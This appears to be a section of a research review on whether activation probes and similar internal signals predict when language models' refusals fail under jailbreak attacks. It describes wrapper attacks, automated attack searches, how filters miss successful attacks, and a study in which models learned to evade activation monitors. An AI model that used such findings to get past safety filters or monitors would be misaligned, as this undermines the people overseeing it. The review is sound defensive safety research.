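In a recursive loop, software feeds a model's output back to it as the next input, as happens when an AI agent works through a task in many steps. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much inserted text it takes to move such a loop out of a settled pattern. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops.

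The states here are pieces of text. A separate embedding model turns recent text from the loop into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into clusters. The study doesn't use GPT-4o-mini's activations, so its results can't directly validate a signal computed from them. The study is useful mainly for its method, the most careful of those covered here.

Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of text partway through a run and compared the run's final cluster with that of an undisturbed run from the same prompt. When the text came from other loops of the same kind, about 40 tokens were enough to make the final clusters differ in half of the runs. But random sampling alone made two undisturbed runs from the same prompt end in different clusters about 35% of the time. The largest effect above this baseline was about 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

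A run can also leave its cluster and come back, so Kaplanski counted the runs that jumped to another cluster at the insertion and were still outside the original one at the end. With 400-token insertions, this share was only about 36%. Much of this apparent stability came from the software's memory limit rather than the model. The software kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so it deleted the inserted text within 10 to 15 steps. When it kept the whole history, 96% of runs jumped after insertions of 1,500 tokens or more, and between 74% and 79% were still outside at the end, which means only about one displaced run in five had returned.

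The update rule can also make behaviour look fragile. When each output replaced the previous text and the experimenter substituted inserted text for an output, the inserted text became the next state, and nearly every run switched clusters. When the model received the inserted text as input but its own output still became the next state, between 12% and 32% of runs switched.

One apparent difference between attractors largely disappeared when Kaplanski checked it. With the full history, the share of runs that stayed in the cluster they had jumped to fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000. Part of this drop arose because the text being clustered just after the insertion was mostly the inserted text itself. When the loops ran for another 50 steps, the drop shrank by 73% and was no longer clearly different from zero. Akarlar's asymmetry has not yet been checked in this way.

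Kaplanski warns that a cluster that looks stable may be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt template. Kaplanski calls a pattern "attractor-like" only if it meets at least three of four criteria: the final cluster is predictable from earlier states, the loop revisits or stays in similar states more than chance would explain, the result holds with other embedding models, and the loop shows contraction, collapse or a return to earlier states. A pattern could therefore be called attractor-like without meeting the last criterion, which is the closest to the definition of an attractor. Kaplanski also cautions that these patterns do not prove that the model has internal attractors.

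### Across a map of prompts

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, use the word "basin" for a region of prompts that draw harmful replies. They map prompts on a 25 × 25 grid. One axis is how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other is how much authority the writer claims, for example by posing as an administrator. A language model scores each prompt on both.

To fill the map, a search program starts with 100 prompts and repeatedly alters one, sends the new version to the model under test, and has two other models score the reply from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm. The prompt's harm score is the highest of the ten. In each cell, the program keeps only the prompt with the highest harm score so far. After 15,000 attempts, cells whose prompt scores above 0.5 count as part of a basin.

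| Model | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

One success is enough to mark a cell, so these shares are not attack success rates. For Llama, the program made about 38 attempts per filled cell, so a low success rate per attempt could make success look almost universal. The any-layer rates of Gu and colleagues have the same problem.

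More fundamentally, prompts don't move on this map. The model receives each prompt once, and no rule carries a prompt from one cell to the next, so a prompt cannot return after a disturbance or cross a boundary in the sense of the number example. Like a map that shades all land above 500 metres, this one shows real areas whose shape may be informative, but those areas don't pull in nearby prompts.

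The map shows clustering, but the search produces some of it. Half of the alterations shift an existing prompt along one of the axes, so neighbouring cells often contain versions of the same prompt. A useful control would be to fill each cell with independently written prompts and check whether the harmful cells are still next to each other.

The result for GPT-5 mini also depends on how the score works. The model's average score was 0.47 and its maximum was 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.4, at least about 70% of its cells would have been basins. However, the listed settings suggest that the score gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated confidence, which would limit a reply that both judges voted safe to a score of 0.5. If so, the study's threshold is sensible, and the average of 0.47 may be a poor measure of how harmful the replies were.

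Munshi and colleagues also argue that no continuous defence, meaning one that changes similar prompts in similar ways, can remove these basins without affecting safe prompts. They give a lower limit on the harm score that remains after a defence. This limit falls as a prompt gets further from the nearest safe one, and they report no violations of it in tests of three defences on Llama. But with their estimated constants, the limit is below zero for any prompt more than about 0.006 from a safe one, and the map's cells are 0.04 wide. If distances are measured on the map, the limit is almost always negative. Harm scores can't be negative, so the tests could hardly have found a violation.

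The measured effects of the defences varied a lot. Of the cells that had been basins, 76.5% were still basins with a filter for unusual text, 70.0% with automatic paraphrasing, and 27.3% with a model that rewrote prompts according to a set of principles. A developer can get some idea of which defence helps from this comparison, but not from the bound.

### Whether distance from a basin predicts behaviour

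The most direct test of distance as a predictor concerns hallucination. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) propose in *Hallucination Basins* that a model hallucinates when its activations fall into a region around a default state, which they define as the average activation on uninformative text such as "The" or "Hello". They prove that activations in this region stay there if every layer contracts it, but the proof does not establish whether real layers do.

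One study measures risk by an activation's distance from the centre of the hallucinated cases. It tested this measure on 24 combinations of model and dataset, using 70% of the data for fitting and holding out 30%. The AUROC ranged from 0.508, about chance, for Gemma 2 2B on summaries to 1.000 for three small models on multi-step reasoning questions.

The perfect scores are suspicious. Llama 3.2 1B reached 1.000 at layer 1, before it had done much processing, so some superficial difference between correct and hallucinated examples probably explains the score. The results across tasks also conflict with the theory, which predicts clear basins for questions with one right answer and overlapping basins for common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.571 on questions with one right answer and 0.944 on misconceptions, and Mistral 7B also scored higher on misconceptions.

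Cherukuri and Varshney report a basin in 15 of the 16 combinations where the AUROC was 0.70 or higher, and in none where it was lower. In practice, then, "basin" means that a classifier based on distance worked reasonably well. Their causal experiment has a similar weakness. As they describe the method, they moved activations from correct answers towards the hallucination centre and measured the probability of hallucination with a classifier trained on the two groups. That probability would rise for any two groups that the classifier can separate.

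In Akarlar's study, a probe on the prompt's activations predicted, before the model generated anything, how often each of 61 prompts would lead to a hallucination. The correlation was 0.78 on prompts left out of the fitting. But the probe had mostly learned to recognise the type of prompt, and some types led to far more hallucinations than others. Within two of the types, questions about invented people and sentences with a false premise, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.20. For factual questions it was 0.45, but with only 14 prompts this could be chance.

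None of these studies has shown that basin depth predicts unsafe behaviour on new prompts. The language experiment by Finlayson and colleagues is the best reason to think it might, because a basin's position improved predictions on text the researchers had not used for tuning. The same probe could measure the barrier between refusal and compliance for several hundred harmful requests. Researchers could then reword each request and check whether the refusals with the lowest barriers fail most often. They could also check whether barrier height predicts these failures better than the gap between the first-token logits, which takes much less compute to measure.

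## Studies that separate harmful from harmless prompts

In the most common kind of study, researchers observe a model without disturbing it. They run prompts already labeled harmful or harmless through the model and record its activations before it writes a reply. They fit a score on some of the prompts and report how well it separates the two classes among the rest, usually as an AUROC. Because they don't have to generate or judge replies, they can test many models on thousands of prompts with little compute.

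These studies often report AUROCs above 0.95. A score can be that high because activations reflect how harmful a request is, or because the two classes differ in topic, length or source. Either way, the score does not measure whether activations can identify fragile refusals.

### Geometry-Lite

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts came from seven safety benchmarks, including ToxicChat, which collects messages from real users, and XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with similar safe ones to find models that refuse too readily. At every layer, they computed three margins from the activation h at the last token of the prompt. All three are positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side, the reverse of the toy example in the first section.

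- The class-mean margin is ‖h − μᵤ‖ − ‖h − μₛ‖, where μᵤ and μₛ are the average activations of the unsafe and safe training prompts. It is positive if h is closer to the safe average.
- The nearest-neighbour margin is the average distance from h to the eight nearest unsafe training prompts, minus the average distance to the eight nearest safe ones. It uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two activations.
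- The linear margin is the score from a logistic regression fitted at that layer.

A model with 32 layers therefore gives three lists of 32 margins for each prompt. Sim and Park summarize each list with 13 numbers: seven for position, two for layer-to-layer change and four for shape. The table shows some of these numbers for an invented five-layer model with margins of 1, −1, −2, −1 and −3.

| Kind of summary | Example | Value |
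|---|---|---|
| Position | Final margin | −3 |
| Position | Share of layers below zero | 80% |
| Layer-to-layer change | Total movement towards the unsafe side | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
| Shape | First layer below zero | 2 |
| Shape | Total movement in either direction | 6 |

A final logistic regression combines all 39 numbers into one score. Sim and Park compared it with six alternatives that also use activations. One of them, an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence step by step), received only the differences between successive layers' activations.

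The next table gives averages over the nine models for Geometry-Lite and four of the alternatives. Each percentage is the share of unsafe prompts that a method caught when its threshold flagged 5% of safe ones. The hard benchmarks are BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Sim and Park chose before they compared the methods. For the last column, they tested on each of the seven benchmarks after training on the other six.

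| Method | AUROC, all benchmarks | Caught, all benchmarks | Caught, hard benchmarks | AUROC, benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 68.6% | 43.5% | 0.842 |
| Class-mean scores from all layers | 0.911 | 57.4% | 41.7% | 0.889 |
| LSTM on differences between layers | 0.945 | 69.4% | 44.8% | 0.897 |
| Linear margins from all layers | 0.954 | 74.7% | 48.0% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0% | 48.4% | 0.898 |

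Geometry-Lite's lead over the best single layer is small in AUROC but matters more at a strict threshold. If a filter may flag only 3% of safe prompts, it catches 64.3% of unsafe ones with Geometry-Lite and 56.4% with the best single layer. A plain logistic regression on the linear margins from all layers did almost exactly as well as Geometry-Lite, so the gain comes from combining layers. The 39 summaries are mainly useful for showing which features of the margins matter.

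On the hard benchmarks, every method's AUROC fell by about 0.07, leaving Geometry-Lite's at 0.883. At a threshold that flagged 1% of safe prompts, Geometry-Lite caught 20.6% of unsafe ones, compared with 20.0% for the best single layer. Using many layers therefore helped least when the prompts were difficult and the limit on false alarms was very strict.

The held-out average is 0.898, but results range widely, from 0.763 on BeaverTails to 0.996 on XSTest. The XSTest result is encouraging because many of that benchmark's safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. A score based only on such words would do badly on it.

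### Position and movement

Some researchers expect the useful information to be in how an activation moves between layers. Sim and Park tested this by training the final classifier on one kind of summary at a time.

| Summaries used | AUROC, all benchmarks | AUROC, benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|
| Position (21 numbers) | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Layer-to-layer change (6) | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape (12) | 0.851 | 0.776 |
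| All (39) | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Position alone predicted about as well as position, change and shape combined. Across 23,481 predictions, adding change and shape corrected 108 mistakes and introduced 62 new ones. An unsafe prompt typically has margins on the unsafe side at many layers, and how the margins got there adds little to the prediction.

The comparison slightly favors position, which has more than three times as many numbers as change. One of position's numbers is also the average change per layer (the final margin minus the first, divided by the number of steps), which could reasonably count as change instead.

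The LSTM received only differences between layers and still almost matched Geometry-Lite on held-out benchmarks. This doesn't show that movement matters independently of position, because those differences add up to the last layer's activation minus the first layer's, and a network that receives all of them can reconstruct much of the final position. It does limit Sim and Park's finding to their particular measures of movement, which add almost nothing once a classifier has the positions.

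In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues take a seemingly opposite view, arguing that a detector should follow how safety-related information develops and fades across layers. To build their detector, Sentinel, they train a probe at each layer, keep the layers whose probes work well, and drop any that respond to different attacks much as an already chosen layer does. They then join the activations from the remaining five to eight layers into one vector and feed it to a small classifier.

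Sentinel's input is a set of positions. Liu and colleagues measured how much rewording a prompt changes its activations at each layer, but they used this to analyse attacks. They did not compare Sentinel with a detector that had only the changes between layers, so Sentinel's results can't show that movement is better than position.

The training data also make the two studies hard to compare. Sentinel's 1,000 harmful examples were descriptions that software generated from explicit images. For its 1,000 harmless examples, Liu and colleagues instructed an OpenAI model to write sentences about the warmth and happiness of home life. A classifier could separate the two sets by detecting sexual content, or even the OpenAI model's style, without representing harm in general.

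Sentinel's accuracy was between 88% and nearly 100% on three collections of prompts for image generators. On a broader collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model. Its accuracy of about 84% on that collection is misleading. For Qwen3 4B, the published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful and that Sentinel flagged nearly every text, including the harmless ones.

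Both studies support using several layers for disguised requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, when a harmful prompt opened with a phrase such as "The following content is fictional", detection stayed high in early layers but fell sharply in deeper ones. When Sim and Park held out WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.990 for Geometry-Lite.

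### Entropy along the prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for changes from one prompt token to the next within a layer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an activation from an earlier layer. This gives a probability for each possible next token, as if the model ended at that layer. They then computed the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many tokens share the probability and low when one token has most of it.

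The score that worked best on two of the three models was monotonicity, the share of steps along the prompt at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and up for Gemma 7B. If the entropies for a short prompt in Llama are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, two of the three steps go down, so the score is 0.67.

Nikolenko and colleagues first compared three collections of harmful prompts with two collections of harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from UltraChat, which contains ordinary assistant conversations, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. At layer 22 of Llama, the average AUROC was 0.941. They then replaced these harmless prompts with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, from 0.941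 to 0.347 for Qwen, and from 0.759 to 0.436 for Gemma.

The individual results for Llama, rounded to two decimals, are more informative than the averages.

| Harmful prompts | Against UltraChat | Against WildJailbreak | Against JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| HarmBench | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two classes. Overlap would explain values near 0.5, but not 0.09. A value of 0.09 means the harmless prompt looked more like an attack in 91% of pairs. All nine values are consistent with a single ranking of the collections by typical score. AdvBench and the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench score highest, followed by HarmBench, StrongREJECT, UltraChat and WildJailbreak. Since a harmless collection is among the highest, the score must depend heavily on something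 other than harm.

Prompt length is one possible explanation. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy, and leave comparisons with length, wording and topic to future work. At the first layer they tested in Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt separated the original classes with an AUROC of 0.930, almost as well as monotonicity at layer 22. Length could explain this result too, because a longer prompt has more tokens and so more chances to include a very high value. The first-layer result also weakens the paper's claim that the useful signal is mainly in trends at intermediate layers.

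Some activation-based scores separate harmful from harmless prompts in JailbreakBench. When Sim and Park held out this benchmark, one of the seven they used, Geometry-Lite achieved an AUROC of 0.862, and the simpler class-mean scores reached 0.937. Differences between datasets can't explain the result, because both kinds of prompt come from JailbreakBench.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

This problem remains even when many datasets are combined, if the same datasets supply both the training and test prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, office emails, and documents with hidden instructions for an AI agent. Fomin then trained a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

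Cross-validation that split the prompts at random gave an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, training on all the datasets except one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each dataset, which gave an AUROC of 0.912. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap between the two methods was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by recognizing their source, without using their meaning. Another logistic regression on the same layer's activations identified the source dataset correctly 89% of the time. Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap, however, because it still averaged 12.5 points in five datasets that contained both classes.

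Detection rates also varied widely around the average. With Llama, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With Qwen 3.5 2B, it caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A developer could not have predicted these failures from a cross-validated AUROC above 0.99.

Part of the gap may have other causes. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a type of attack, so some test prompts may be harder because that type is new to the classifier. The overall AUROC also pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two similar datasets), and these scores may not be calibrated to the same scale.

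Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that depend on a particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the classifier, 14 lost at least half of their weight, or changed sign, when one dataset was left out of training. But removing those 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that dataset-dependent features cause the gap.

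Attempts to remove information about the source didn't help much either. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Erasing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the directions that identify a dataset also seem to help detect attacks, so a developer can't delete them without losing accuracy.

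Sim and Park's results suggest that simpler scores may generalize better to new data. On the training benchmarks, the linear margin separated the classes about 2.6 times as widely as the class-mean margin, relative to the spread within each class. When each of the three hard benchmarks was held out, the linear margin kept 31% of its separation, while the class-mean margin kept 95%. In these held-out tests, a version of Geometry-Lite that used only class-mean margins had a higher AUROC than the full version (0.837 against 0.821). At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts, it caught 37.5% of unsafe ones, compared with 29.1% for the full version.

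One possible explanation comes from the toy example in the first section, where logistic regression tilted its boundary to cancel the effect of length. If length shifted activations in a different direction in new prompts, the same tilt would cause mistakes. The difference of means ignores such relationships, so it performs worse on familiar data, but its accuracy should drop less when they change.

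Both Fomin and Liu et al. compared activation-based classifiers with existing text filters. A stricter comparison would use a simple text classifier trained on the same prompts as the activation-based score. Thapliyal's simple probe separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly on three collections without running any of the language model's layers, so an AUROC of 0.95 from activations may reflect little beyond what a simple text classifier could detect.

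### Separation and stability

Even when topic, style and source are controlled, a perfect AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts doesn't show whether a score can identify fragile refusals. Suppose a score gives two harmful prompts 9 and 8 and two harmless prompts 2 and 1, so its AUROC is 1. The model refuses one of the harmful prompts in all 20 runs and the other in only 11. A developer looking for fragile refusals needs to tell these two prompts apart, but AUROC only compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. It would still be 1 if the two harmful prompts swapped scores or both scored 8.

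Harmful and harmless prompts can separate even in models with no safety training. The Llama and Gemma models in the entropy study were base models, which developers had not trained to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also reports that jailbreak and benign prompts have distinguishable activations in a Mamba model, and describes these patterns as independent of "output quality or alignment stage". If prompts separate whether or not a model has learned to refuse them, separation alone isn't evidence that a refusal will hold.

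Another reason for caution is that Fomin took activations at the last token of the user's message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at this position reflect harmfulness more than refusal.

When Liu and colleagues placed harmful requests in wrappers such as role play, refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6%. Such probes can therefore still flag a request after the model has stopped refusing it, which makes them useful as filters but also means that a high probe score is weak evidence that the model will refuse.

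## Studies that compare the signal with what the model did

To find out whether activation scores predict which harmful requests a model will answer, researchers have to collect the model's replies, judge each one, and compare the judgments with the scores. Showing that the scores separate harmful from harmless prompts does not show this.

### The same requests, plain and wrapped

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and prepared two versions of each, one plain and one inside a wrapper. They spread five wrappers evenly over both groups, so a wrapper did not indicate whether a request was harmful. Llama 3.1 8B answered the harmful requests at temperature 0, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged whether each reply was harmful.

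Their score comes from attention weights rather than directly from activations. The model computes these weights from its activations, and they set how much one position draws on another. They read the weights at a fixed point in the prompt that a wrapper doesn't move. A classifier trained on 2,000 other prompts, half of them harmful, converts the weights into a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for requests that look more harmful.

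| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the 100 harmful requests | 5 | 27 |
| AUROC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for requests that drew a harmful reply against those that did not | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made harmful replies about five times as common, but it also made the score worse at detecting the requests that led to them. The reported effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score by about 0.22 for harmful requests and raised it by about 0.03 for harmless ones.

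The bottom row shows the main result. Among wrapped requests, a successful attack outscored a failed one in only 22% of pairs. The 95% interval for this AUROC runs from 0.109 to 0.343, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Using only one reply per request doesn't seem to have affected the result much. When Luo and colleagues sampled five replies to each request at temperature 1, the AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252 under three definitions of success.

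Some of the reversal comes from differences between wrappers. Two of the five wrappers produced 21 of the 27 successes, so a score that was merely lower for those two would also have a low AUROC. When the researchers removed each wrapper's average, the AUROC rose to 0.333 (0.236 to 0.444), a weaker but still clear reversal.

### What a filter would block

Suppose a developer blocks every prompt that scores above a threshold. Luo and colleagues set one threshold to flag 5% of a set of harmless prompts, and it flagged 5.7% of a separate harmless set. A second threshold, set to flag 10%, flagged 11.1%. The table shows the effect of each filter on the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

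| Filter | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Requests admitted | Harmful replies among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 73 | 0 of 27 | 100 | 27 (27%) |
| 5% target | 31 of 73 | 4 of 27 | 65 | 23 (35%) |
| 10% target | 59 of 73 | 8 of 27 | 33 | 19 (58%) |

At the 5% target, the filter blocks 35 requests, but 31 of them would have failed without it. The number of harmful replies falls from 27 to 23. Their share of the remaining replies rises because the filter blocks a larger proportion of the failed requests than of the successful ones.

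The filter does stop four of the 27 successful attacks, while blocking 5.7% of requests at random would stop one or two. The rising share also depends on the test set containing only harmful requests. After the researchers added the 100 wrapped harmless requests, the harmful share among admitted prompts was 0.7 percentage points higher than under random blocking, compared with 8.4 points before. In ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless, this difference would probably be even smaller.

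Luo and colleagues estimate that the reversal accounts for only 24% of the attacks that get through at the 5% target, or about five requests. They estimate that the filter would have missed another 53% even without a wrapper, and that the remaining 23% pass because wrapping lowers scores in general. At the 10% target, the reversal's share rises to 53%.

### Why a successful attack may score lower

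Luo and colleagues suggest that a wrapper can weaken the features that a classifier of harmful intent relies on and separately change whatever determines whether the model complies. A wrapper that does both would lower the classifier's score and succeed more often. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiments do not trace the cause.

Part of the reversal could have a simpler cause. The model may refuse when its internal representation of harm is strong enough, and the score may capture part of that representation. Requests with a strong representation would then get high scores and be refused, so most harmful replies would come from requests with lower scores. This would produce a reversal even without wrappers. The plain requests do show one, but it is based on only five harmful replies.

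The researchers ran a similar simulation when they examined the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention steps. Heads that separated harmful from harmless requests well tended to rank outcomes in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two abilities. But the average correlation was still −0.71 in a simulation where success depended only on whether the overall score was below a threshold. The researchers therefore consider the pattern mostly mechanical, not evidence that different heads represent intent and outcome.

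Milder requests might both score low and be more likely to get an answer. That can't fully explain the reversal, which remained after Luo and colleagues adjusted for each request's plain score, its plain outcome and the wrapper.

A high score is therefore some evidence that a refusal will hold. Reversing the ranking changes the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.780. Of the 35 wrapped requests above the filter's 5% threshold, 31 (89%) failed, compared with 73% of all wrapped requests. But a developer can use the score this way only for requests already known to be harmful. In live traffic, a low score could come from a harmful request that will succeed or from a harmless one, so a filter can't simply block requests with low scores.

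### Other signals, models, attacks and judges

Four other internal scores gave the same result. They separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.751 to 0.828, but their AUROCs for outcomes were between 0.145 and 0.248. One of them, which is closer to the activation-based scores in other studies, uses the logit lens at each layer to compare refusal words with agreement words. Its AUROCs were 0.782 for intent and 0.248 for outcomes.

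Results varied more between models. With the same Llama scores, the outcome AUROC was 0.163 for Qwen 2.5 7B's replies and 0.491, about chance, for Mistral 7B's. Mistral had already given harmful replies to 68 of the 100 plain requests, and wrapping the requests raised this only to 70, so its result provides little evidence about attacks that break a refusal. Qwen gave only 10 harmful replies to wrapped requests, so its AUROC is imprecise. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores on each model and tested them against every model's replies, the AUROC was clearly below chance in six of the nine combinations and clearly above it in none.

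They also tested seven published attack methods on Llama, each with 50 to 200 requests. A second judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, labelled the same replies.

| Attack method | Harmful replies, plain → attacked (Llama Guard) | Outcome AUROC (Llama Guard) | Outcome AUROC (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 10% → 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 10% → 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GCG | 11% → 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
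| AutoDAN | 5% → 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| PAIR | 5% → 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| TAP | 2% → 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 2% → 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |

Six of these 14 AUROCs are clearly below 0.5, none is clearly above it, and several are close to chance. The reversal is therefore common but not universal. All 23 combinations of model, attack and judge use the same 200 requests, and Luo and colleagues calculate that together they provide about as much information as 2.5 independent tests. The pooled AUROC is 0.313, with an interval from 0.212 to 0.422.

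The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. For the Best-of-N attack, Llama Guard labelled 94% of replies harmful and Qwen3 only 26%. In the main experiment, Llama Guard labelled 27 of the 100 wrapped requests as successes and Qwen3 labelled 14 of those 27, but the AUROC was 0.220 with either set of labels. Several attack methods also used Llama Guard to guide their search, so Qwen3 is the more independent judge for those methods. The researchers excluded a third judge because it marked about 30% of plain refusals as successful attacks. They did not have people check the labels.

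### Training on outcomes

A score trained to recognise harm may fail to predict outcomes even when the model's internals contain the information needed to predict them. Luo and colleagues tested this by training a new classifier on the same attention weights, with Llama Guard's classifications of the replies as labels. In each split, they kept all versions of a request together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising which requests worked.

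The new classifier's AUROC on wrapped harmful requests was 0.930. With shuffled labels it was 0.497, which suggests that overfitting does not explain the result. If the filter from the earlier example used this classifier and blocked the same number of requests, about 6% of the requests it let through would draw a harmful reply, instead of 35%.

Some wrappers worked far more often than others, so some of this performance could come from recognising the wrapper. But a baseline that used each wrapper's actual success rate reached only about 0.77, so the classifier must also distinguish between requests in the same wrapper. When the researchers left one wrapper out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was still 0.875 (0.800 to 0.939). These conclusions depend partly on the judge. With Qwen3's labels the AUROC was 0.883, but those labels included only 14 successes, too few to show whether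 the classifier did more than recognise wrappers.

They repeated the experiment on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, 133 of which drew harmful replies, and the AUROC fell to 0.725. This figure comes from cross-validation within WildJailbreak, so it does not show that a classifier trained on one dataset works on another. The best text-only baseline, a logistic regression on word frequencies, reached 0.651. The internal signal's estimated advantage was 0.077, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.139, so it could be quite small. Llama Guard, which was given only the prompt's text and was not trained on these outcomes, reached 0.625.

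The internal states therefore contain some information about outcomes that these text classifiers did not detect, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. It is less clear how much this information adds in practice, because text alone can be a strong baseline, as it was for predicting unstable responses in Larsen's study.

### Attack types that the probe has not seen

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained outcome probes on a much wider range of attacks in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They used 300 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in 35 attack forms, which made 10,800 attempts. Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters responded to them, and an automatic grader labelled each attempt a success or a failure.

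For each model, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over all layers and trained three kinds of probe: a linear one, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small neural network), and a small transformer. The training and test sets contained roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right about half the time. They then left out each of the ten most successful attack types in turn, trained the probes on the others, and tested them on the missing type. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of probe.

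| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Accuracy on known attack types | Mean accuracy on attack types left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 0.70–0.77 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 0.86–0.88 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 0.81–0.83 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 0.87–0.89 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 0.79–0.81 | 0.41–0.51 |

The accuracies on known attacks are hard to interpret because a probe can do well by recognising only the attack type. Suppose one type succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, with equal numbers of attempts. A probe that recognises the type and predicts its usual result would be right 90% of the time, even if it can't distinguish between two requests using the same type. For Ministral, the success rates of the attack types ranged from about zero to more than 90%. Kirch and colleagues did not compare their probes with such a baseline.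 Unlike Luo and colleagues, they also split attempts at random, so other versions of a test request could appear in the training data.

A probe that relied on recognising attack types would do badly on new ones, which is consistent with the results in the right-hand column. Kirch and colleagues conclude instead that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt, which could also be true. They also point out that there might be a universal feature their probes can't detect.

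The fall in accuracy may exaggerate the problem. Judging by the sample sizes, each test on a left-out attack probably used all 300 of its attempts, most of which failed in four of the five models. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best attack succeeded 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time, well above any of the probes' averages. A probe trained on equal numbers of successes and failures predicts success too often when most attempts fail. It might still rank attempts usefully, but measuring that would require AUROC rather than accuracy.

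These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.875 that Luo and colleagues found on a held-out wrapper. Their five wrappers all add short text around an otherwise unchanged request, while the 35 attack types of Kirch and colleagues vary far more. An outcome probe is therefore likely to work best on attacks that resemble those in its training data.

Kirch and colleagues also tested whether their probes had found features that affect the model's behaviour. Without intervention, the five models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Shifting activations away from what the MLP probe associated with success reduced compliance to 4.8%. The same test with the linear probe reduced it only to 15.2%, although the two kinds of probe had predicted success about equally well. With both probes, the opposite shift increased compliance. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how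 much control it gave over the model's behaviour, as *The Geometry of Truth* also found.

Relying on a probe is riskier if the probe influences training. Gupta and Jenner (2025) report in *RL-Obfuscation* that models trained against activation monitors learned to evade some kinds of monitor but not others.

### Following the reply as it develops

A signal from the prompt can't include anything that happens during sampling. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead tracked the model's output scores while it wrote. At each token, they calculated a margin by averaging the ten highest logits from a list of compliance words, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and subtracting the same average for refusal words, such as "Sorry" and "cannot". A positive margin means the compliance words have the higher average.

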